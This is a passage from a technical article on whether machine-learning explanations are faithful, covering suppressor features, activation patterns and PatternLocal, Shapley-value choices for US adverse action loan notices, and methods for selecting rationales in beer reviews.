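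Crediting X2 can be defended as faithful because the model computes with it. If X2 changes from −1.5 to 0 while X1 stays fixed, the output changes class, so X2 is a cause of the output. Leaving X2 out of an explanation could also hinder debugging. If the classifier moves to a site where the noise in the two features is uncorrelated, its accuracy falls to about 78%, worse than using X1 alone, and an engineer who believed X2 was unimportant would look for the fault in the wrong place. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging.

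Haufe and colleagues answer that changing one feature while holding the other fixed ignores how the data behave. In the simpler case, where X1 = Y − X2, raising X2 by 1 in the world lowers X1 by 1, so their sum stays the same. With correlated noise, the classifier's output is also statistically independent of X2, despite the weight of −0.8. They argue that such examples call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. The examples are a good reason not to interpret a weight without looking at the data, but they don't show that the weight is irrelevant, because a broken sensor can change X2 without changing X1.

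No attribution method can satisfy both sides of this disagreement. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised Integrated Gradients, require that a feature receive credit if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output also differs. When that feature is X2, giving it credit violates the statistical association property.

Both sides are right, but they answer different questions. Altering either X1 or X2 separately would change the output, but only X1 carries information about the target on its own. An explanation misleads when someone takes the answer to one question as the answer to the other. Haufe and colleagues recognize that people need different explanations. A developer may only want to know which inputs the model can do without. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex needs to know whether the model exploits information about sex or removes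 sex's influence from other features, which the weight alone cannot show.

The requirement has its own problem with features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe consider a target that is the product of two features. If each feature is a fair coin flip scored as +1 or −1, neither is associated with the target on its own, so judging them one at a time would deny credit to both, even though together they determine the target.

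Their solution is to calculate Shapley values as if someone had set the other features by intervention rather than observed them. This removes the credit for breakfast in the diabetes example but would keep it for the two coins. However, the user has to supply a diagram of what causes what, which data alone generally cannot provide.

Suppressors in real data may also carry a little information about the target. Wilming and colleagues concede that it is then unclear how much importance a correct explanation should assign to them.

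### Activation patterns

For linear models, the 2014 work by Haufe and co-authors also offered a remedy, the activation pattern. A weight describes how the output responds to a feature. An activation pattern instead describes how each feature varies with the output across the dataset:

aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f)

For X2, this is the covariance of H2 with H1 − 0.8 × H2, which is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. For X1, it is 1 + 1 − 0.64 = 1.36. The calculation uses the same classifier and weights but gives the suppressor no credit. Other methods that rely on correlations in the training data also gave X2 a score of zero in the analysis by Wilming and colleagues.

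In the experiment with tiny pictures, activation patterns and closely related methods came close to a perfect score when the signal was strong. But Wilming, Budding and colleagues defined the correct pixels as those associated with the class, so any method that credited suppressors automatically lost points. The scores show which methods meet this requirement but can't justify the requirement itself. Two of the best methods are meant to explain individual pictures, but their heatmap for a single picture was nearly the same as for the whole dataset and barely resembled the picture.

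Activation patterns can have the opposite problem from gradients, giving credit to a feature that is informative but unused. Suppose the dataset also contains X3, another noisy reading of Y, and the classifier ignores it. X3 still varies with the output because both vary with Y, so it gets a positive score even though deleting it would not change the output. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only features that are associated with the target and also receive credit from a conventional method. That would leave X1 in this example, but it would still discard both coins.

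### PatternLocal

A single pattern for the whole dataset is of limited use for a non-linear model, because the same feature can raise the output for one input and lower it for another. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to models that add up a separate curve for each feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which can be applied to any model and explains one input at a time.

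PatternLocal starts with a linear approximation of the model around the input, for instance from LIME. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates the approximation's output f̃ for each. Finally, it measures how each feature varies with that output:

aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f̃) / (Var(f̃) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the result stable when there are few nearby examples. Gjølbye and colleagues use the approximation's output rather than the true label because the label reflects the task instead of the model.

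One example used to illustrate PatternLocal has three features, s1 + d, s2 − d and d, where s1 and s2 are signals and d is a distraction. The class depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. Gradients and LIME credit d, which is a suppressor, while PatternLocal reduces its average score almost to zero. Taken literally, the statistical association property would deny credit to all three features, because none is associated with the class by itself. PatternLocal still credits the first two, which seems more useful.

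Gjølbye and colleagues also prove that the third score is exactly zero, but their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a narrow neighborhood, the examples vary by about the same amount in every direction, and the correlations that identify d as noise largely disappear. The scores then drift back toward the original weights. The neighborhood therefore has to be small enough for a linear approximation to fit and large enough to reveal the correlated noise.

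The main experiments used XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 artificial pictures. Each contains small block shapes that determine its class, on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes neighboring pixels vary together, so background pixels become suppressors. In one task, the class depended on the combination of two shapes, and in another, the shapes were moved and rotated at random. PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other explanation methods on both. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the task that combined shapes, the other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed about the same, which is good evidence that it handles suppressors as intended. But when the shapes were moved and rotated against smoothed noise, simple edge detectors that don't use the model did at least as well as PatternLocal.

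Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The classifier had to distinguish regular from irregular lesions, and the correct heatmap covered only the lesions. The distance in the table measures how far a heatmap's importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better. PatternLocal and LIME scored image patches rather than individual pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues calculated the results once with all the scores and once with only those above 0.9 out of 1.

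| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, top scores | Importance outside lesions, all scores | Importance outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

With all scores, PatternLocal barely improved on LIME and did worse than the edge filter. With only the top scores, it had the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients put less importance outside the lesions on average, though the amount varied greatly between scans. Gjølbye and colleagues consider using only the top scores more realistic, since people tend to look at the most important patches. Some of the error arises because the patches do not follow the outlines of the lesions.

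They also tuned the methods against the correct heatmaps, trying 200 combinations of settings. PatternLocal had four settings to tune and LIME had one, while several competitors had none. Someone explaining a real model has no correct heatmap to tune against, so performance outside the benchmarks could be worse.

PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each input, which may be hard to get when the data are private or scarce. It requires the same position to mean roughly the same thing in every example, which is reasonable for brain scans taken from a standard angle but not for ordinary photographs. In the published version, Gjølbye and colleagues add a test on brain-wave recordings of people imagining movements, and report that the explanations are physiologically plausible. Real recordings have no known correct explanation, so the test cannot establish that those explanations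 are faithful.

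## Reasons given to refused loan applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, so the law partly determines what an explanation should name. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The lender must send an adverse action notice that states the principal reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant how to get them.

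Congress wanted applicants to learn where they fell short. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which mentions a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and overextended finances. Congress also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this works only if the reasons are faithful. Otherwise, a lender could design its explanations to cite harmless features when a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, was the real reason for the refusal.

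Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons can relate only to factors in that system, and the lender cannot leave out a principal one. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, reminds lenders that citing internal policy or a failing score is not enough. But a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

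These rules require the stated reasons to be faithful, whether or not they are plausible. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to name it in the notice, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

Lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for each factor and make the reasons easy to find. Under the official interpretation, lenders may identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. They may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. A neural network has no such points, so the lender needs an attribution method to calculate something equivalent.

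### Guidance in force in late 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars that bore on loan refusals by AI. The 2022 circular confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms, and the 2023 circular covered the sample forms that lenders use to list reasons. The bureau withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it does not appear to have replaced either circular.

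The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies after the withdrawal. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The main change removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be illegal because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The amendment kept the notice requirement and the ban on intentional discrimination. Two nonprofit groups sued over the changes on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the legal center representing them.

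The OCC (2026), the federal office that supervises national banks, issued a framework on November 4 to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. It applies mainly to generative models and agents. A separate bulletin on model risk covers other models, which would include an ordinary credit-scoring network. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, complained that the framework ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

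Some states are adding their own duties. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and to let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This will help applicants find mistakes, but it won't show them which data decided the case. To learn that, they still depend on the federal notice and on the method the lender chose to produce it.

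### Shapley values

Many attribution tools use the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's earnings among its members. The calculation starts with none of the applicant's features known, reveals them one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected output. Because that change can depend on which features are already known, the method averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

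Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in set S are known, and let n be the number of features. The credit for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and the fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output.

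The difficulty is in v(S), because a model needs a value for every input and cannot run on half an application. The conditional version averages the output over people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional version keeps the known values and draws the others from the whole population, as if they had nothing to do with each other:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This choice is why SHAP gave two different answers in the example with the noisy signal, depending on whether it allowed for the correlation.

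A simpler model shows the difference. Let x₁ measure how late an applicant pays card bills and x₂ how late they pay phone bills, both in standard deviations from the average. Both follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The lender's risk score is f(x) = x₁, so it ignores phone bills. One applicant is at (2, 2), so they pay both kinds of bill two standard deviations later than average.

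| Features known | Expected score, conditional | Expected score, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Card bills only | 2 | 2 |
| Phone bills only | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The versions differ only in the third row. People who pay their phone bills this late have an average x₁ of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the conditional version gives an expected score of 1.8. The interventional version does not use this connection and gives the population average of 0.

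The conditional version gives card bills 2 and phone bills 0 if card bills come first. If phone bills come first, they get 1.8 and card bills get the remaining 0.2. The averages over the two orders are 1.1 for card bills and 0.9 for phone bills. The interventional version gives card bills 2 and phone bills 0 in either order.

A lender that used the conditional version and listed two reasons would tell this applicant that late phone bills counted against them. That would be a proxy rationale, and it would break the rule that reasons relate only to factors in the scoring system. The applicant might then pay phone bills on time for a year without improving their score.

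### The case for each version

The interventional version never credits an input the model ignores, as the notice rules require. It also changes some inputs while holding others fixed, which fits the definition of a cause of the output.

Its weakness is that it runs the model on people who don't exist. Among applicants with x₂ = 2, x₁ has an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so someone with x₁ = 0 would be about four standard deviations below average. This is harmless for f(x) = x₁ because the same formula applies everywhere. But a trained model's training data contains no such applicants, and nothing in its training determines its output for them.

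Suppose the model also learned to add 10 to the score whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 3. Fewer than one applicant in a billion would meet that condition, so in practice the model behaves as before. But the interventional version combines this applicant's card record with random phone records, and about 16% of those combinations meet the condition. The interventional credits change from 2 and 0 to about 2.8 and −0.8, so the notice would partly reflect a rule that affects almost no one. The conditional credits stay at 1.1 and 0.9.

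The main argument for the conditional version is that it gives the same explanation for any two models whose outputs match for every realistic applicant. It can also show that an output carries information about something the model never received. If x₂ were the applicant's sex, the interventional version would give it no credit, however closely the scores tracked it. The conditional version would reveal the connection but not whether it was unfair, because a legitimate factor that differs between men and women would also produce it.

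Grouping the inputs can avoid part of the dispute. If the lender combines the two into one factor called "payment history", both versions give that factor a credit of 2. The reason is then accurate, but the applicant doesn't learn that only the card bills count.

### Tests by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlated inputs affect popular methods. They generated two kinds of dataset, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, they had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino consider typical of credit and economic data. The target was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

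They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features by importance using SHAP, LIME, permutation importance (which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy) and partial dependence plots (which track the average output as one feature varies). A score of 1 means a method put the top ten features in the same order as the true weights. Over 500 runs with independent features, the scores were close to 1. With correlated features, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight took their place.

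These figures are worrying for a lender, which usually has only one dataset and one model. But the true weights describe how Cickovic and Serafino generated the data, which may differ from what a model learned. A random forest can rely on a feature whose true weight is zero because it correlates with a feature that does have weight. An explanation method that credits the zero-weight feature is faithful to the forest but loses points in the test. The linear regression is the best model for checking the explanation method itself, because with 50,000 rows its fitted weights should be close to the true ones. A bad ranking for that model would probably be due to the explanation method.

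Cickovic and Serafino doubt that the conditional version is a practical solution. It requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of computation and is unreliable when there are many features. They suggest explaining groups of related features instead, but add that with many correlated variables, even defining the groups can become a research project.

### Customers who report bugs

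Even if a lender chooses the right version and describes its model perfectly, the reason it gives could still mislead about the world. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a page in the SHAP software's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives the example of a company that wants to predict which customers will renew a subscription. Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers, so they knew what caused renewals, and trained a model on eight features. SHAP ranked discounts, advertising and the number of bugs a customer had reported as the most important.

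According to the SHAP values, the model predicts that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. This describes the model accurately, and the prediction is justified because the pattern holds in the data. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and take the trouble to report them. They also renew more often. Need for the product is therefore a confounder, and the company has no record of it.

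In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely. Dillon and colleagues imagine telling the chief of engineering to introduce new bugs to keep customers. Discounts show the opposite pattern. They make renewal slightly more likely, but because the sales staff give the largest discounts to people who seem least interested, the model associates discounts with customers leaving.

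An explanation that cites advertising is more deceptive because it sounds reasonable. Advertising raises the model's prediction of renewal, although it has no effect on renewal in the simulation. The company advertises more to frequent users and just after an upgrade. Frequent use and recent upgrades are both associated with renewal, so advertising acts as a proxy for them.

The company has the data to correct this mistake. Dillon and colleagues predicted both advertising and renewal from the other recorded features, then checked whether the unpredicted parts of the two were related. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). The same approach would not correct the estimate for bug reports, because it can adjust only for measured confounders. The model got the effect of the regional economy, one of the eight features, about right because the economy was unrelated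 to the other features and to customers' need for the product.

The age of a car could play the same role in lending as the bug reports. Suppose people with old cars default more often because they have less in savings. A notice citing the car's age would be faithful, and an applicant who bought a newer car would get a better score but have less money left to repay the loan. The notice rules allow this because they require only that the lender describe its scoring system accurately.

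### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

A lender or auditor can use many measures to check a notice for faithfulness. In their November 2026 paper, Shanklin and colleagues examine comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. To calculate infidelity, an evaluator changes the inputs at random, uses the attribution to predict how much the score will move, and averages the squared error. Any two of these three measures can give opposite rankings.

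Azzolin and colleagues, whom the paper cites, responded to such conflicts by concluding that faithfulness may not be a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects. Shanklin and colleagues instead think faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because it requires accuracy but doesn't specify what an explanation claims.

Each measure can be broken into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs given to the model. The assessment determines what counts in the explanation's favor on each comparison, and the aggregation combines the results into one number.

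| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | How far the score falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The named features alone | How much of the score remains | Mean |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |

Even a measure with a fixed formula can give different results depending on how a feature is removed. In the late-payment example, replacing card bills with their average lowers the score from 2 to 0, while estimating them from the phone bills lowers it only to 1.8. The second method gives phone bills a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.2, although the model never uses them.

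Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and conclude that the measures disagree because they test different claims, not because some measure the same thing badly. The conclusion is convincing for those eight, but the researchers selected them for variety and left out tests that retrain the model. They also accept that measurement errors can add to the disagreement, for instance when removing features produces unnatural inputs.

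### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

The three components are useful in practice only if people can determine them in a real setting. Shanklin and colleagues try to determine them for a procedure that Nair and other researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed for writing adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure.

The procedure first groups related features into factors that a notice could name, such as credit history. Starting from a reference profile that the model would approve, it then switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch raises the log-odds of default, a rescaled version of the probability. As with any Shapley value, it averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. The notice names the factors with the largest averages. This method resembles the interventional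 version, but it takes the missing values from a single profile instead of the whole population.

Choosing reasons this way is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a particular measure of faithfulness. The measure is computed by replacing various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and recording, for each group, how far the model's score falls and what share of the factors named in the notice was replaced. The notice's faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities.

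The main reason given for a refusal can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose a scoring system adds 1 point of risk for each late payment and 0.05 points for each percent of the credit limit in use. A refused applicant has three late payments and uses 60% of the limit. Compared with someone who was barely approved, with two late payments and 20% of the limit in use, the applicant has 1 more point from late payments and 2 more from credit use. Compared with an excellent customer, with no late payments and 10% in use, the applicant has 3 more points from late payments and 2.5 more from credit use. The main reason changes from credit use to late payments, and both answers describe the model correctly.

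Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and to show them where they fell short. One of the two methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people who only just passed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although Nair and colleagues' worked example uses a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. The argument for a reference near the threshold is sound given the purpose of the notice, but the official interpretation equally accepts a comparison with all applicants, so a lender that prefers a different reference has some legal support.

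The setting is less helpful for factors that act together. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when an applicant has both. A past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
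| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The interacting factor that comes second in the order gets all 4 points, so each of the two averages 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries, even though correcting either interacting factor would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

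Ranking factors by the last column would fix this notice but make others worse. Suppose the 4 points applied to anyone with either problem, just as the complaint filter reacts to either of two words, and a second applicant had both problems. Correcting only one would change nothing, so both factors would score zero, although together they may have caused the refusal. The Shapley values would still be 2 each, so the bank's procedure would send both applicants the same notice, even though the first can remove the 4 points by correcting one entry and the second has to correct both.

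## Rationales taken from the wrong part of a beer review

The BeerAdvocate dataset contains 1.5 million reviews that describe a beer's appearance, smell and palate (its taste and feel in the mouth), with a separate rating for each. Beers that smell good also tend to taste good, so a model that should explain a smell rating can easily pick out words about taste instead. This is why researchers have long used the dataset to study selected rationales.

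Most of this work uses the selector-and-predictor design that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016, as does the imagined film-review system. The selector picks perhaps 10% to 30% of a review's words, and the predictor uses only those words to classify the rating of one aspect, such as smell, as positive or negative. As in the film example, a selector can signal the answer through its choice of words. But even without signaling, if the selected words are about taste, the rationale may be faithful to a predictor that uses taste as a surrogate for smell.

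The training reviews come with ratings but no marks showing which words matter, so the selector has to learn from the ratings alone.

### The mutual information objective

Let X be the review, Z the selected words and Y the rating. The standard objective is to choose the Z that maximizes the mutual information:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the rating before reading anything, measured in bits, and H(Y | Z) is what remains after reading the selected words. Extra terms limit the number of selected words and favor unbroken passages. The exact values of H(Y) and H(Y | Z) are unknown, so in practice both networks learn to reduce the predictor's error.

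The formula does not take into account what the words are about. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the smell text, the palate text and the reviewer's overall verdict each predict the smell rating with 90% accuracy. In that case, the objective does not favor the smell text over the other two.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, give a toy example in which brand quality is a confounder. Half the beers come from good brands and half from bad ones. The taste text is favorable for 90% of beers from good brands and 10% of those from bad brands, and so is the smell text. The smell rating agrees with the smell text 90% of the time.

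If the taste text is favorable, the brand is good with probability 0.9. The smell text is then favorable with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the smell rating is positive with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. But once the smell text is known, the taste text gives no further information about the smell rating. If the smell text is favorable, the rating is positive 90% of the time, whatever the reviewer wrote about taste.

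In this example, the smell passage scores better on the objective because it provides 0.53 bits of information about the rating, against 0.20 for the taste passage, but training can still lead the selector to taste. The selector starts by choosing words more or less at random, and moving toward either passage reduces the error. If it reaches the taste passage first, the predictor learns to rely on that passage, which reinforces the selector's choice.

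### Invariance across environments

Chang and colleagues' remedy requires training data from several environments, or groups of reviews with different statistics. The selector should choose text whose relationship to the rating is the same in every environment. Suppose the toy reviews are split by brand quality. When the taste text is favorable, the smell rating is positive 82% of the time for good brands but only 18% for bad ones. When the smell text is favorable, the smell rating is positive 90% of the time for both.

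To enforce this, Chang and colleagues train two predictors on the selected words and give one of them the environment each review came from as an extra input. If that predictor does better, the meaning of the selected text depends on the environment, and they penalize the selector in proportion to the gap.

The method assumes that the right text has the same relationship to the rating in every environment, and that the environments differ in ways that expose the surrogate. Splitting the toy reviews at random would leave taste at 75.6% in both halves, so it would not expose the surrogate. Chang and colleagues grouped the real reviews by how well the other ratings predicted the target rating, but many datasets have no other ratings. The grouping also uses the target rating, so a review's group may provide information about that rating beyond what the smell text provides. The method assumes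 that this cannot happen.

### Conditional independence

Liu, Wang and colleagues do without environments. D-separation is a rule for working out, from a diagram of causes, which variables become independent once others are known. In the toy case, knowing the smell text makes taste and the smell rating independent. The selector should therefore choose words that leave the rest of the review with nothing to add:

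P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X)

During training, the predictor makes one prediction from the full review and another from the selected words alone. The selector learns to reduce the difference between the two predicted probability distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Liu and colleagues assume that the rating has no effect on the text, but Chang and colleagues treat the overall verdict as partly a result of the smell rating. In their example, the probability of a positive smell rating is 0.9 when the text about smell is favorable, and about 0.99 when the verdict is favorable too. Because the verdict adds information beyond the smell text, the conditional-independence rule would include it.

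With exact probabilities, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing mutual information, because the average divergence equals H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X) and the selector cannot change H(Y | X). Any improvement therefore has to come from how the networks learn, perhaps because training on full reviews stops the predictor from specializing in taste.

A later method by the same group avoids this equivalence. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, remove the selected words and reward the selector if the prediction from the remaining text changes. These are the values for the toy case, in bits:

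| Text selected | Mutual information | Divergence from full review | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Taste | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Color of the bottle | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

The first two columns always add up to 0.53, and in both, taste does better than an irrelevant detail. In the last column, taste does no better than the color of the bottle, so the selector gains nothing by moving toward taste. But this method essentially uses comprehensiveness as a training objective, so it has the same weakness when a reviewer describes the smell twice.

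### Necessity and sufficiency

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, score each selected word by the probability that the label would be y with the word included and something else without it. Under three assumptions, this equals a simple difference:

Score of word j = P(y | all selected words) − P(y | selected words except j)

- Consistency: imposing a selection gives the same label as observing that selection.
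- Ignorability: the text contains everything that could affect both the selection and the label.
- Monotonicity: changing a correct choice about a word never turns a wrong label into the right one.

Monotonicity often fails during training. When it does, the difference (or zero, if the difference is negative) is still a lower bound on the true score, so Zhang and colleagues train the selector to increase this bound. They estimate it by masking a random sample of the selected words, one at a time.

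Suppose each passage in the toy case is a single word, and both are favorable and selected. Removing taste leaves the probability of a positive rating at 0.9, so taste scores zero. Removing smell lowers the probability to 0.756, so smell scores 0.144. The method can therefore remove taste from a rationale that already includes smell. But when taste is selected alone, it scores 0.756 − 0.5 = 0.256, which is lower than the 0.4 for smell alone but not low enough to rule taste out. If two selected words are each sufficient, like "broken" and "refund" in the complaint filter, both would score zero.

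### Overlap with human marks

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from comparing the words they select with text that people marked as relevant. Precision is the share of selected words that people marked, recall is the share of marked words that the method selected, and F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 100.

In Chang and colleagues' experiment with 20-word rationales, the plain selector had an F1 of 12 for appearance, while the invariant selector had 53. Their prediction accuracies were much closer, at 78% and 81%, so it was hard to tell from accuracy that the plain selector was choosing the wrong text.

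Later papers report the following F1 scores for rationales containing about 10% of the words:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain selector, as reported in 2023 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Plain selector, rerun in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| Invariance | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Conditional independence | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Change when removed | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

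The 2023 paper on conditional independence copied its plain-selector scores from earlier work. Compared with those scores, its method gained 40 points on appearance and 29 on palate. When Liu and colleagues reran the plain selector a year later, those gains shrank to 4 points and less than 1. The gain on smell remained large, but the plain selector's score there had a standard deviation of 21.7 over five runs, so it probably found the right text in only some runs. The invariance scores are also copied, and a new run might improve them too.

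Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a larger pretrained network, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. Their method scored 39.0 on smell, compared with 27.6 for a plain selector, but gained only 8 points on appearance and 4 on palate. They also found that one competing method selected much better rationales with a lower learning rate or less training. These experiments, now mainly of historical interest, show that the surrogate problem is real but do not establish which remedy works best.

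### Planted punctuation

Punctuation added by researchers gives a clearer test because it cannot be the reason for a rating. Chang and colleagues usually added a comma to positive movie reviews and a period to negative ones. The pairing held for 90% of the reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, then mostly reversed in the test data. Zhang and colleagues added punctuation to beer reviews, and the pairing held for 80% of them.

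| Planted marks selected | Plain selector | Invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78.2% | 0% | Not tested |
| Beer reviews, smell | 97.4% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| Beer reviews, palate | 55.7% | 7.2% | 3.0% |

On the movie reviews, the invariant selector was also more accurate on the test data, at 87% against 72%. The movie test suits the method unusually well because its environments differ in exactly the correlation the method is designed to detect. The beer test had a single pairing rate, which may be why the invariant selector did worse there. Necessity and sufficiency had only a small advantage over invariance on either aspect.

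A selector can also avoid a meaningless comma more easily than it can avoid text about taste, which contains real opinions in varied wording. It could pass this test and still explain a smell rating with words about taste.

### Selectors and language models since 2025

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, address incomplete rationales. In their example, "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to predict a positive rating, so once the selector has picked one half, adding the other barely raises mutual information. They instead reward the selector for choosing text that produces a large internal response in the predictor's network, on the theory that networks respond more strongly to features they have learned to use. With about 15% of the words selected, F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.7 on appearance and from 65.8 to 68.7 on smell, averaged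 over five runs. This should help a selector pick out complete passages, but a predictor that has learned to use text about taste would presumably respond strongly to that text too.

Another approach changes the data. Plyler, Green and Chi (2021), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, turn "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific" into "This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific" and reverse the smell rating. The praise for taste now appears with both high and low smell ratings, so it no longer predicts the smell rating. A generative model writes the replacements, but an initial selector chooses what to replace. If it picks the taste text by mistake, the edit instead weakens the link between the smell text and the smell rating. When both passages are equally informative, the method helps only if the selector is wrong less than half the time. *Iterative Counterfactual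 Data Augmentation* (2025) develops an iterative version.

Language models can make the same mistake as the selectors. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify reviews and quote the relevant words. One review described the beer as "opaque orange" with a creamy head. When asked about the beer's appearance, the model correctly answered "positive" but quoted praise for the balance of styles, the aftertaste and the carbonation.

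With two worked examples in the prompt, the model had F1 scores of 15.7 on appearance, 20.6 on smell and 16.4 on palate. After training on the ratings, it scored 60.2, 59.8 and 50.4, similar to the small selectors. The comparison is rough because Llama could choose how much to quote, while the selectors had a fixed budget. Llama is also a small model from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

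Researchers now also use language models to create the reference marks. *LIME-LLM* (2026) did this for a dataset of movie-review sentences and another of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers first compared several language models' marks with human marks on hate-speech data, then wrote 30 example rationales for each new dataset to guide the annotation. They kept only cases in which the language model also predicted the correct label. This filter can still keep a correct label given for the wrong reason, as in Llama's answer about the orange beer.

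### What the marks record

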